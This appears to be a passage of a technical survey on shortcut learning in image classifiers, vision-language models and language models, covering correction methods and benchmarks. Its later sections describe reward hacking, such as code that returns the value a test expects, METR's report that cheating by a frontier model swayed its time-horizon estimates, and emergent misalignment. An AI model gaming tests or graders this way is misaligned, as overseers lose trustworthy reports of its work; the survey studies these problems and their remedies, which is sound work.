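The wide search was a weakness. In most of the datasets, each of the rarest groups had two validation images, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A single image could change the average over the four groups by 12.5 points.

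A network that gets half the images in such a group right has a one-in-four chance of getting both validation images right by luck. If a developer tries 20 settings with this same accuracy, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets both images right is more than 99%.

On asymmetric Blond, validation accuracy was highest when P-ClArC was applied after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest when it was applied after the sixth. On Follicles, the researchers chose a version of P-ClArC that scored 76.6% on the test set, while a version that differed only in how it estimated the cue's direction would have scored 81.1%. Group DRO had fewer settings to choose from, which probably made its results more consistent.

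A hospital with two images from a rare group can't reliably tell whether a correction has worked for that group, whichever method it uses. Better labels would not solve this, because the problem is too few images.

### Finding the groups automatically

Since hospitals rarely have labels for the cue, Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy makes a heat map of what the network relied on in each image, then places images with similar maps close together. If the network relied on a background in one cluster and an object in another, a person can label the two clusters.

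SpRAy found almost perfect labels for Squares but no usable labels for four of the nine tests. In one of the remaining tests, which used the watermarked portraits, only 20% of the images it placed in one rare group had the right cue label. It also picked up other patterns, such as a black bar across some of the tissue images. Automatic clustering almost never gave good labels, so the researchers usually drew the clusters by hand. They knew which cue to look for, and doubt that someone who didn't could have found it.

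The errors worsened results on the medical images. On asymmetric Camelyon17, DFR, Group DRO and P-ClArC each gained about 6 points with true labels, but only 1 to 2 points with SpRAy's labels. On Follicles, RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network. Alloula's team found that the methods tolerate errors, but it scattered those errors at random across larger groups. When a group has only eight training images, a few wrong labels can change what the group represents.

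Chance also affected the results. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with SpRAy's labels and 79.6% with the true labels, even though the two sets of labels were almost identical. A gap of several points between two methods in this study is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Labelling only the common images

Ahsan and colleagues offer a possible way around the shortage of exceptions. They used photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), where coloured bandages appear beside 50% of benign lesions but only 0.5% of malignant ones. A network can learn that a bandage means a benign lesion, so the worst group is malignant lesions with bandages. A clinic with the same proportions would need about 5,000 malignant images to find 25 with bandages.

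Their method adds a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the main network's features with a larger number of units, few of which are active at once. They set to zero the 1% of units whose activity is most closely related to the presence of a bandage and leave the rest of the main network unchanged.

A standard ResNet-50 scored 33.5% on malignant lesions with bandages. With 25 labelled images from each of the four groups, the new method raised this to 74.9%, while DFR lowered it to 20.6%. With 200 per group, DFR reached 73.0%, nearly matching the new method.

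The method did nearly as well, at 74.3%, when the labelled images were all benign. This is useful because benign lesions with bandages are easy to find. The method only needs to learn how the network represents a bandage, and it can do that without examples of bandages beside malignant lesions.

The result was weaker with AlexNet, an older network. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 38.6% to 52.8% with 25 labels per group, but DFR did better when more labels were available. The team tested only on held-out ISIC images, 100 from each group, and not on patients from another clinic.

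## Large vision and vision-language models

Larger models trained on broader data do much better on the older shortcut benchmarks, but they still rely on misleading cues in natural photographs. Fine-tuning can reduce this reliance, even for types of cue missing from the fine-tuning data, but it has also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions.

### What pretraining changes

A pretrained network needs little further training to do well on Waterbirds. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) used DFR to train only the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the Waterbirds validation set. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, close to the 91% that group DRO reaches by training the whole network with group labels. The researchers conclude that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main test of whether a method improves features, especially after large-scale pretraining.

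Results on CelebA depend less on pretraining. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), the paper that introduced DFR, the method reached 85% accuracy in the worst group without ImageNet pretraining. The best results on both datasets needed pretraining as well as training on the dataset itself.

CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, can classify pictures without any training on the task. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested it on Waterbirds:

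| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

CLIP wasn't trained on the skewed Waterbirds training set, but its accuracy on waterbirds still fell by 18 points when they appeared on land. The paper's own model was less sensitive to the background despite learning from only 12 million image-text pairs, so training on more data doesn't guarantee that a model will rely less on the background.

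Training a new last layer can also make a model rely on a shortcut again. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) ranked the images in each ImageNet class by how strongly they showed the class's usual spurious features, then compared 89 models' accuracy at the two ends of each ranking. Training a new last layer on ImageNet while keeping the image encoder fixed significantly reduced CLIP's effective robustness. The encoder's features hadn't changed, so the drop came from how the new layer used them. Models also tended to have large accuracy gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models, so switching models may not avoid a class's shortcut.

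*From What to How* (2025) found that larger versions of CLIP were better at telling a class's true images from misleading ones. CLIP was more robust than ordinary linear classifiers to spurious visual cues, but much less robust to text in the image and to ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine. Training on captions can therefore reduce one kind of error and introduce others.

### Unusual backgrounds in natural photographs

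In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and Chen (2024) tested CLIP on CounterAnimal, a set of natural photographs of animals against common and unusual backgrounds. CLIP models with different architectures and pretraining data all relied on the backgrounds, but the backgrounds had little influence on models trained on ImageNet. They also found that larger CLIP models and better pretraining data reduced the reliance on backgrounds.

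The comparison with ImageNet models is not entirely fair to CLIP. According to *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025), CounterAnimal's easy and hard sets were based on CLIP's own accuracy. The benchmark therefore has a drop for CLIP built in, and a model with different weaknesses will tend to show a smaller one.

Agarwal and colleagues also checked how many of CLIP's errors come from the background. They grouped parts of each image into regions, blocked CLIP's attention to one region at a time and measured how much the image's match with the predicted label weakened. They counted an error as background-driven if the most important regions lay mainly in the background. One CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. Background-driven errors therefore affected 2.0% of the easy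 images and 3.4% of the hard ones, which explains about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. In most of the other errors, the model confused similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

This method probably misses some of the background's influence. Grassland could tip a close decision towards "cheetah" even if the animal remained the most important region. The same team ran a more direct test, using an image editor to change the background while keeping the object, for 33 ImageNet classes and 20 backgrounds. Accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with almost no change for some classes and drops of more than 50 points for others. The editor may also have altered some of the objects, so the backgrounds may not account for the whole drop.

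*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) gives another reason for caution about CounterAnimal. Its method, OCCAM, is designed to separate the object from its surroundings, but it barely changed the accuracy gaps between common and unusual backgrounds for two CLIP models, which stayed at about 10 and 6 points. CLIP does use backgrounds, but the gaps on CounterAnimal don't measure how much.

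### How SpuriVerse finds its shortcuts

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in text. They learn from such large collections that nobody can label all the cues in advance. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from a model's mistakes and worked back to the cues:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and collected its 11,225 errors.
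2. They asked GPT-4o which errors could be due to a spurious correlation and what the cue was. It selected 1,717, of which human reviewers accepted 194.
3. For each of these, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. Stable Diffusion made ten images from each description, and people checked them.
4. They kept a question if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. This left 124.

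In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunlight and the model answers that the weather is rainy. The generated images show sunny scenes with and without an umbrella. The final benchmark combines each original question with its ten generated images that contain the cue, making 1,364 questions.

The last filter is fairly loose, because 30 points is a difference of only three images out of ten. If a model gets half of each set right, a cue with no effect would still pass about 13% of the time by chance. With three independent models, it would pass on at least one about 35% of the time. Human review makes such cases less likely, but some of the 124 cues may have little real effect. A few categories also don't fit the idea of a shortcut well. For example, mistaking a mannequin for a person could be a recognition error.

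### Scores below chance

The researchers tested 15 models. These are some of the results, with ordinary questions drawn at random from the same benchmarks:

| Model | Original questions | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
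| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |

All 15 models did worse than random guessing on the original questions. GPT-4o's low score means little, because the benchmark consists of questions it had already got wrong. But the other models would have scored about 41% if they had merely lacked the relevant information, so their lower scores suggest that something in these images leads different models to the same wrong answer.

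The gap between the generated images and ordinary questions is 30 to 50 points, but the cue may not cause all of it, because the ordinary questions weren't selected for difficulty. The generated images without the cue would be a better comparison, but the main results don't include them.

Model size made no consistent difference. The 90-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 11-billion version on both kinds of question with cues, though the gap on the original questions was only eight out of 124. Warning the models about spurious features helped more, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9% while lowering it by only 2 points on ordinary ones.

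These models are all from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones have improved on other visual tests. In one category of *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 scored 42.4%, GPT-5.5 55.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 66.3%. But errors on such a general test can have many causes, so the scores don't show whether newer models rely less on shortcuts.

### Fine-tuning that reaches new types of cue

The SpuriVerse team then tested transfer directly. They fine-tuned two models on 70% of the cue types, used 10% for validation and tested on the remaining 20%, so no cue type in the test appeared in the fine-tuning data. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, in that order:

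| Fine-tuning data | Original questions, new cues | Generated images, new cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% / 35.2% | 39.2% / 41.9% | 73.4% / 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% / 34.4% | 51.4% / 38.2% | 71.2% / 79.8% |
| Original questions with cues | 59.2% / 45.6% | 60.5% / 45.1% | 66.5% / 81.4% |
| Generated images with cues | 80.0% / 78.4% | 79.1% / 75.6% | 56.8% / 67.2% |
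| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% / 64.8% | 68.9% / 64.6% | 64.7% / 74.5% |

After fine-tuning on generated images, accuracy on natural photographs with new types of cue roughly doubled, rising by around 40 points. The test sets were small, with about 25 original questions each, but the gain was far larger than the variation between runs.

It is less clear what the models learned. In every fine-tuning example with a cue, the answer the cue suggests is wrong, so a model could do well by learning to reject that answer. The average chance score of 40.7% fits a mix of about 63% two-option and 37% four-option questions. On such a mix, a model that always rejected the answer the cue suggests and guessed among the rest would score about 75%, close to the actual scores of 76% to 80%.

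Such a rule would lower accuracy wherever the obvious answer is right, and accuracy on ordinary questions did fall, by 14 and 17 points. But the models still answered most ordinary questions correctly, so they can't have applied the rule everywhere. The researchers suggest instead that the models learned to attend to the whole scene, and that some of their earlier accuracy on ordinary questions had come from shortcuts. Testing the fine-tuned models on the generated images without cues would help distinguish the two explanations.

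Mixing in ordinary questions cut the loss to 7–9 points but also reduced the gain. The best mixture depends on how often misleading cues appear in practice. If one in ten questions contains a misleading cue, fine-tuning Qwen on generated images alone lowers its overall accuracy from 76.6% to 68.3%. If about a quarter do, fine-tuning leaves overall accuracy unchanged.

### Training a model on its own mistakes

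A developer can also collect a model's errors automatically and train on them. Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, tried this on Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with about 8 billion parameters. They used natural photographs from the COCO and GQA collections, but a program generated the yes-or-no questions from the collections' annotations. The questions came in pairs with opposite answers, such as whether a car is above a skateboard and whether it is below it. A pair counted as correct only if the model answered both questions correctly.

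In a sample of 100 apparent failures, 37 had a wrong label and another 18 were ambiguous, so fewer than half were clear errors by the model. Another problem was that the failures had patterns in their wording. Classifiers that were given the questions but not the images got both answers right for 73.2% of new failure pairs.

To reduce the first problem, the researchers kept a pair only when at least two of three other AI models agreed with its labels. They then trained added weights, equal to 1% of the model, on these pairs and on general instructions. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on new failure pairs from 10.0% to 82.8%.

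A separate test gives a better idea of the real improvement. One of the researchers labelled 747 pairs that nobody had selected for failure:

| Accuracy on unselected pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 87.4% | 92.4% |
| Spatial relations | 66.7% | 96.8% |
| Negation | 88.7% | 79.7% |

Accuracy also rose from 70.8% to 97.5% on the spatial pairs whose wording pointed to the wrong answer, so the spatial improvement didn't come only from wording. Training had appeared to repair 88.9% of new negation failures, but accuracy on unselected negation pairs fell. Most of the drop was in negated questions about absent objects, which were rare in the training data. Without the label check, overall accuracy on the unselected pairs fell to 80.8%, below the original model's.

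Even the spatial improvement didn't carry over reliably. On another set of controlled photographs, the share with correct answers to questions about objects under other objects fell from 84.5% to 26.4%. Accuracy at comparing two images fell from 74.3% to 49.6%, and fell about as far after training on the general instructions alone. Testing only on held-out failures would have missed all of these losses.

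### Fewer errors or fewer claims

Related cues can lead vision-language models to mention objects that aren't in the image, which researchers call hallucination. For instance, a model may describe a knife and fork because the image contains a plate. Several methods are designed to correct this while the model generates its answer, without retraining.

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested six of these methods on three models with 7 billion parameters each. They measured both false mentions in descriptions of natural photographs and recall, the share of real objects that the model mentioned. On one of the models, descriptions with fewer false mentions also tended to cover fewer real objects, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.70 on the two benchmarks. The team calls this risk suppression. For example, a model can make fewer mistakes by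 replacing a detailed description of a kitchen with "a room with some furniture", without getting better at recognizing objects.

Two of the six methods kept recall steady while reducing false mentions on one benchmark. But the gains didn't carry over to MMSTAR, a broader test with questions chosen because answering them requires the image. Of 18 results on fine-grained perception there, only two improved by more than a point. Fazli and colleagues didn't test larger models or methods that retrain the model.

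PURGE, a framework from *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), retrains the model. In one version, it splits each photograph into an image of only the object and an image of only the surroundings. Training preserves the model's "yes" to whether the object is present when shown the object, and reduces its confidence in that answer when shown only the surroundings. The researchers applied PURGE to CLIP and to vision-language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using Waterbirds and natural photographs with masked or filled-in regions. They report fewer hallucinations and steady or better overall performance in most settings. Because the method teaches models to answer "no" more often, recall is especially important to check.

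### Language as help and as a shortcut

Language might help a vision model by supplying information that labels lack. The label "waterbird", for example, doesn't indicate that the model should use the bird's shape rather than the lake. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of using a language model to train ResNets and small vision transformers. In the explicit version, images of two classes get similar features if their class descriptions are similar. In the implicit version, the image features pass through a frozen part of a language model before reaching the last layer.

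| Accuracy | Standard training | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with a tint for each class | 16.5% | 18.2% | 18.5% |
| CelebA, women who are not blond | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
| CelebA, blond men | 56.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

The tinted pictures have a synthetic tint, and Waterbirds was made by pasting photographs together. The CelebA portraits are natural, but they were selected so that the training data contain almost no examples of two groups. The method helped a lot on CelebA and very little on the tinted pictures. On Waterbirds, it scored far below the 60% to 73% that standard training has reached with pretrained networks in other papers.

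Explicit guidance also raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings and other renditions, from 10.6% to 15.0%. But it raised accuracy on the ordinary test set by almost 7 points, so the ImageNet-R gain may come from a generally better network.

Larger models can use language as a shortcut. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters an image and a caption with a missing word. In one image, women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. A model filling in what the women are playing may choose "volleyball" because that is the more likely word after "on the beach". The study diagnoses this problem but doesn't test a training method.

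In cases where the text alone led a model to the wrong word, the researchers asked it simpler questions about the picture. When Gemma 3 4B kept the wrong word after seeing the image, it still recognised the correct activity 92.9% of the time and who was doing it 87.5% of the time. But it rejected the false alternatives, such as women playing volleyball, only 16.1% of the time, compared with 59.8% when the image did correct its answer.

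Part of this pattern could come from a tendency to answer "yes", which was correct for the first two kinds of question and wrong for the third. But a constant tendency couldn't explain the difference between 16.1% and 59.8%. The model often had the relevant visual information but didn't use it in its answer.

Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026), in *PragMatch*, found a similar gap in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The task was to tell whether a caption was sarcastic about a social media picture or belonged to a different picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal scores separated the two kinds of caption well, with an AUROC of 0.90. But the model classified both captions for a picture correctly only 13.4% of the time, because it almost always answered "not sarcastic". Adding misleading text to the pictures or captions also changed the models' answers, even though the relation between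 picture and caption stayed the same.

### A narrow blocked model and an explorer that can unlearn

Roadblocks were designed for networks that have learned the shortcut and little else. A large pretrained model has already learned many features, which causes two problems for the framework.

The first question is what to block. If the blocked model can recognise a waterbird from the lake, the beak or the feet, the editor has to remove all three to stop it recognising the bird, which leaves nothing for the explorer to learn from. The blocked model would therefore have to rely on far fewer cues than the model it is meant to improve.

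*Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to help train an auxiliary biased model. Diffusion models generate pictures from random noise step by step, and they reproduce the correlations in their training data. The biased model is trained only on generated pictures that follow the shortcut, so it can't memorise the real exceptions. It then guides the training of a second network. The two versions of the method reached 90.8% and 91.6% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds. On BAR, they reached 70.4% and 72.8%, compared with 51.9% for standard training. On ordinary CIFAR-10, with no added shortcut, accuracy rose by about a point, so the method avoided the large losses that LfF suffered on unbiased digits. The networks were still small, with a DenseNet-121 as the biased model and a ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 as the second network, and the method assumes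 a strong correlation, of about 95% or more.

The roadblock loss also needs adjusting for the number of classes. When the blocked model is fully confident, its average squared distance from the uniform target is (1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*) for *n* classes. This is 0.25 for two classes but only about 0.001 for ImageNet's 1,000, so the weight on the loss would have to be about 250 times larger to have the same effect. To apply the loss to a model that writes free text, someone would first have to choose a set of possible answers.

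The second problem is that a pretrained vision-language model, used as the explorer, already connects umbrellas with rain. The explorer in the original digit experiments learned from altered images, so it had little chance to connect colour with the label. Training a pretrained model on pictures without umbrellas does little to weaken the connection it already has, and umbrellas may mislead it again as soon as they reappear. The fine-tuning on SpuriVerse used pictures in which the cue was present and pointed to the wrong answer, so an editor for large models would probably have to reverse cues as well as remove them.

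### Editors that change one thing

The original autoencoder mostly added noise and blur to photographs, but a diffusion model can replace a whole background. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, come closest to the editor that roadblocks need. They use a diffusion model to add or remove a suspected cue, then measure how much the classifier's answer changes. They note that the cues in earlier work of this kind, such as coloured patches on photographs of skin, are much easier to edit than a pacemaker in a chest X-ray. To save time, they estimate the direction of each edit from a denoised version of the image instead of working backwards through the whole diffusion model.

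The user has to name the cue for such an editor, whereas the roadblock framework is meant to find it automatically. *SPELUNKA* (2026) could supply candidate cues. In its method, one model captions a set of images and another extracts every object, description and setting from the captions. The method then looks for those that a vision-language model wrongly associates with a given query. It would miss any cue that the captions don't mention, such as a faint marker on an X-ray.

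Edited images can also contain a new shortcut. If the editor leaves traces wherever it has worked, the explorer can learn from the traces. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, offer one remedy. They ask an image generator to change everything except the object, compare the picture before and after, and mark the parts that changed. Training then adds a penalty,

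‖(1 − *M*) · ∇*f*‖²,

where *M* is 1 in the unchanged parts and 0 in the edited ones, and ∇*f* measures how strongly each pixel affects the score for the correct class. The penalty is zero if the edited parts have no influence. Nagano and colleagues tested the overall approach, which also covers other ways of mixing data, on locating objects, locating actions in video and classifying images. It relies on the editor leaving the object alone. If the editor changes the bird's beak along with the lake, the penalty teaches the network to ignore the beak.

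An image editor trained on the same biased data as the blocked model may have learned the same correlation. If asked for a waterbird in a forest, it may produce a bird that looks more like a landbird. A generator trained on broader data should do better, but it adds outside knowledge that the original framework did not use.

### The cost of a second model

Training a second network takes little compute for a ResNet-18. If calculating the training adjustments for a large model takes twice as much compute as running it once, standard training uses about three units per image, where one unit is a single run. With roadblocks, the explorer uses the same three units, and the frozen blocked model adds about two, one to make its prediction and one to trace back how each pixel affected it. The total is around 1.7 times the compute of standard training, or 2.7 times if the developer also has to train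 the blocked model, and neither figure includes the editor.

The editor could easily require the most computation. At one second per image, editing CLIP's 400 million training images once would take a single processor nearly 13 years. Ciranni and colleagues needed about 14 hours to train their diffusion model on 19,200 images, even at 64 × 64 pixels.

Fine-tuning takes much less compute. Qi and Wang trained their added weights in 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, and an explorer of this kind could share most of its weights with the original model. But they froze the part of the model that processes images, as did the PURGE experiments on vision-language models. An explorer trained this way could learn new ways to use the existing visual features, but not new features. The results with retrained last layers suggest that this may be enough for birds and everyday objects. It is less likely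 to be enough for medical scans or other images that differ greatly from the pretraining data.

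## Language models and reinforcement learning

Early methods against shortcuts in text were designed for small classifiers, where the shortcut is usually a word or phrase that correlates with the label. In a large language model trained with reinforcement learning, the shortcut is more often a behaviour, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. Some training methods reduce such behaviour, but in the most realistic experiments they mainly stop it from making the model worse in other ways.

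### Text classifiers and the bias-only model

In natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI (MNLI), a model judges how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. Negation words are a cue for contradiction because people who write contradictions for a dataset often just negate the premise. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained a small model on the hypotheses alone. It scored 61.6% on three balanced classes, even though doing the task properly requires the premise.

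Product of experts, one of the strategies that Ravichander and colleagues tested, was a standard remedy for models the size of BERT. It trains the main model on the product of its own probabilities and those of a bias-only model, which sees only the cue:

combined probability of *y* ∝ *p*_bias(*y*) · *p*_main(*y*).

Suppose the hypothesis contains "not" and the bias-only model gives contradiction 90% and the other two labels 5% each. If the main model gives all three labels equal probability, the combined probabilities are also 90%, 5% and 5%. When the correct label is contradiction, the loss is only 0.11, so the main model learns little from the example. When it is one of the other labels, the loss is 3.00, which pushes the main model to learn other features that predict the label. Developers discard the bias-only model before testing.

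*DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces divergence-based regularisation, which discourages a model from relying too heavily on a few words. The method first uses a BERT model to find the three words in each example that contributed most to the correct answer. During training, it hides those words some of the time and penalises the main model if its prediction changes. It hides them more often when a bias-only model can confidently predict the label from those three words alone.

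| | MNLI (inference) | HANS (overlapping words mislead) | FEVER (fact checking) | Symmetric v2 (altered facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.4% | 85.6% | 63.1% |
| Product of experts | 80.7% | 68.5% | 85.4% | 65.3% |
| DBR | 84.5% | 68.6% | 86.4% | 66.4% |

On HANS and Symmetric v2, the out-of-distribution tests for MNLI and FEVER, DBR scores only slightly higher than product of experts, whose scores come from an earlier paper. DBR's clearer advantage is that it loses no accuracy on MNLI. On PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words, DBR raised accuracy from 33.5% to 41.8%, which is still below 50% on a yes-or-no task.

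It is also unclear how many of the hidden words are shortcuts. In "The movie I saw last night is so excellent", hiding "excellent", the most important word, removes the core feature. The bias-only model scored 97% on MNLI examples, but the words were chosen using the correct labels, on examples the first BERT had already trained on, so the score doesn't show that three words are normally enough to predict the label.

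Román Jaimes used newer language models to write counterexamples. GPT-5 mini changed a few words of the premise so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same, and two AI judges had to approve the result. A hypothesis that begins "Nobody is" then appears once with its old label and once with a different one. Fine-tuning on these pairs, mixed with an equal number of ordinary examples, raised the share of pairs in which a model labeled both examples correctly from 63.5% to 81.0%. Accuracy on the ordinary validation set fell by one percentage point, compared with 5.3 points when the ordinary examples were left out of the fine-tuning.

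The test pairs came from the same process and target the same kinds of phrase, so the gain supports only the claim about known cues. The model, ELECTRA-Small, also has only about 14 million parameters, compared with about 110 million for BERT-base, and Li's team left large language models to future work. After being corrected for one cue, the classifier may also have started relying on another, as Ravichander and colleagues found with planted cues.

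### When a grader replaces the label

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a set of tests for code, while for conversation it is often a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. A shortcut here is any way of scoring well without doing the task, and researchers call this reward hacking.

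Suppose a model has to write a program that finds the largest number in a list, and the only test is that 3, 9 and 2 should give 9. A program that always returns 9 passes and earns the same reward as a real solution. As with the red circles, nothing in the training signal favours the intended rule.

Reward models can have shortcuts of their own. A typical reward model gives each answer a score *r* and predicts that people will prefer answer *a* to answer *b* with probability

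1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))).

If people chose the longer answer in 70% of the training comparisons, a reward model that measured only length would be right 70% of the time. It would score the longer answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Length may be a fair guide in those comparisons, because longer answers often contain more information. But once a language model is trained to maximize this score, it can raise its reward by padding its answers.

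A moderate correlation is more dangerous here than in an image classifier, because a language model in reinforcement learning produces its own answers and learns from the ones that score well, whereas a classifier is given its images. If padding raises the score, training will produce more padded answers, including many unlike anything in the original comparisons. A developer could train the reward model on pairs in which the longer answer is worse, or on two versions of one answer that differ only in padding. That should weaken the length cue, but the developer has to think of that cue first, and the reward model may still favour agreement with the user or a confident tone.

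Cheating remains a problem for the strongest models. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimates range from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scores cheating. So large a gap means that cheating affected many of the results that matter for the estimate, but it doesn't show which part of the model's training was responsible.

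### Answers that only look corrected

Language models also follow simple cues in everyday questions. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a question that spread on social media in February 2026: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? Most models recommended walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

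A model that answers "drive" may have understood this, or it may just prefer driving as the safer advice. To distinguish the two, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. In one pair, a couch too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. The table shows how often models chose the action that the requirement calls for. This action is right in the first column, where the requirement is present, and wrong in the second, where it has been removed.

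| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on the questions where the requirement applies, but ranked fourth of ten models when scored on the pairs. All ten models scored higher on those questions alone than on the pairs. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which questions to keep.

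One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on an earlier set of 500 prompts but made it no better at telling apart the two versions in each pair. Only one of twelve planned prompt comparisons showed an improvement. Similarly, an AI judge given the hidden requirement marked nearly every correct answer wrong when the requirement didn't apply. Training against such a judge would teach a model to be cautious in every case.

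None of this involved a training method, but researchers could use pairs of this kind to test whether the models fine-tuned on SpuriVerse learned only to reject the answer that a cue suggests.

### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning comes from Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. It applies something like the roadblock idea inside a language model:

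1. The developer uses interpretability tools to find directions in the model's internal activity, and decides which of them represent an unwanted concept.
2. During fine-tuning, the method removes those directions. If *v* is such a direction, with length 1, it replaces the activity *h* with *h* − *v*(*v* · *h*).
3. After fine-tuning, the developer switches the removal off and uses the model normally.

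If *h* is (3, 4) and the unwanted concept is the first coordinate, the later layers receive (0, 4). Fine-tuning then can't lower the loss by using that coordinate more, so it has to fit the training answers another way. P-ClArC, one of the methods tested on medical images, also projects out a direction, but it does so to correct a network that is already trained, and it leaves the projection in place.

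The researchers tested the method on three fine-tuning tasks. One involved emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also tends to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the fine-tuning task.

Like roadblocks, concept ablation doesn't need training examples that contradict the shortcut. But someone has to recognise which of the model's directions represent the unwanted concept. If the concept is also present in directions that nobody removed, fine-tuning can still use those. And if a removed direction carries part of the wanted skill, the model can't use that direction while learning.

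### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting, which two teams published in October 2025, is simpler because it changes only the training prompts. It is used when the training answers contain both a wanted skill and an unwanted behaviour. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to each prompt, fine-tunes the model on the unchanged answers, and leaves the request out when using the model.

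The usual explanation is that the instruction leaves the model less to learn. The loss on an answer is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives it. Suppose that after an ordinary prompt, a model would give a probability of 1% to a program that cheats on the test, for a loss of 4.6. If an instruction to cheat raises the probability to 60%, the loss is only 0.5, so training does less to make cheating the default. Like the bias-only model in a product of experts, the instruction accounts for the shortcut during training, and the developer then removes it.

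Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on four tasks:

| Task and model | Unwanted behaviour in training | Result with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Python problems, Qwen2 7B | Returning the value that the visible test expects | With two of four prompts, more correct solutions than before fine-tuning |
| Scoring restaurant reviews, Llama 3 8B | Scoring reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
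| Greatest common divisors, Gemma 2B | Agreeing with the user | Less agreement with wrong answers, usually with slightly lower accuracy |
| Replies to online posts, Qwen2 7B | Harassment | Four of five prompts gave less harassment than a safety instruction used only at test time |

The review task is the closest to the benchmarks for image classifiers. In training, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4, and the others always had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern. The training data contained no exceptions to the pattern, but inoculation worked because the developer could describe the cue in words. Prompts that named the wrong cue, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

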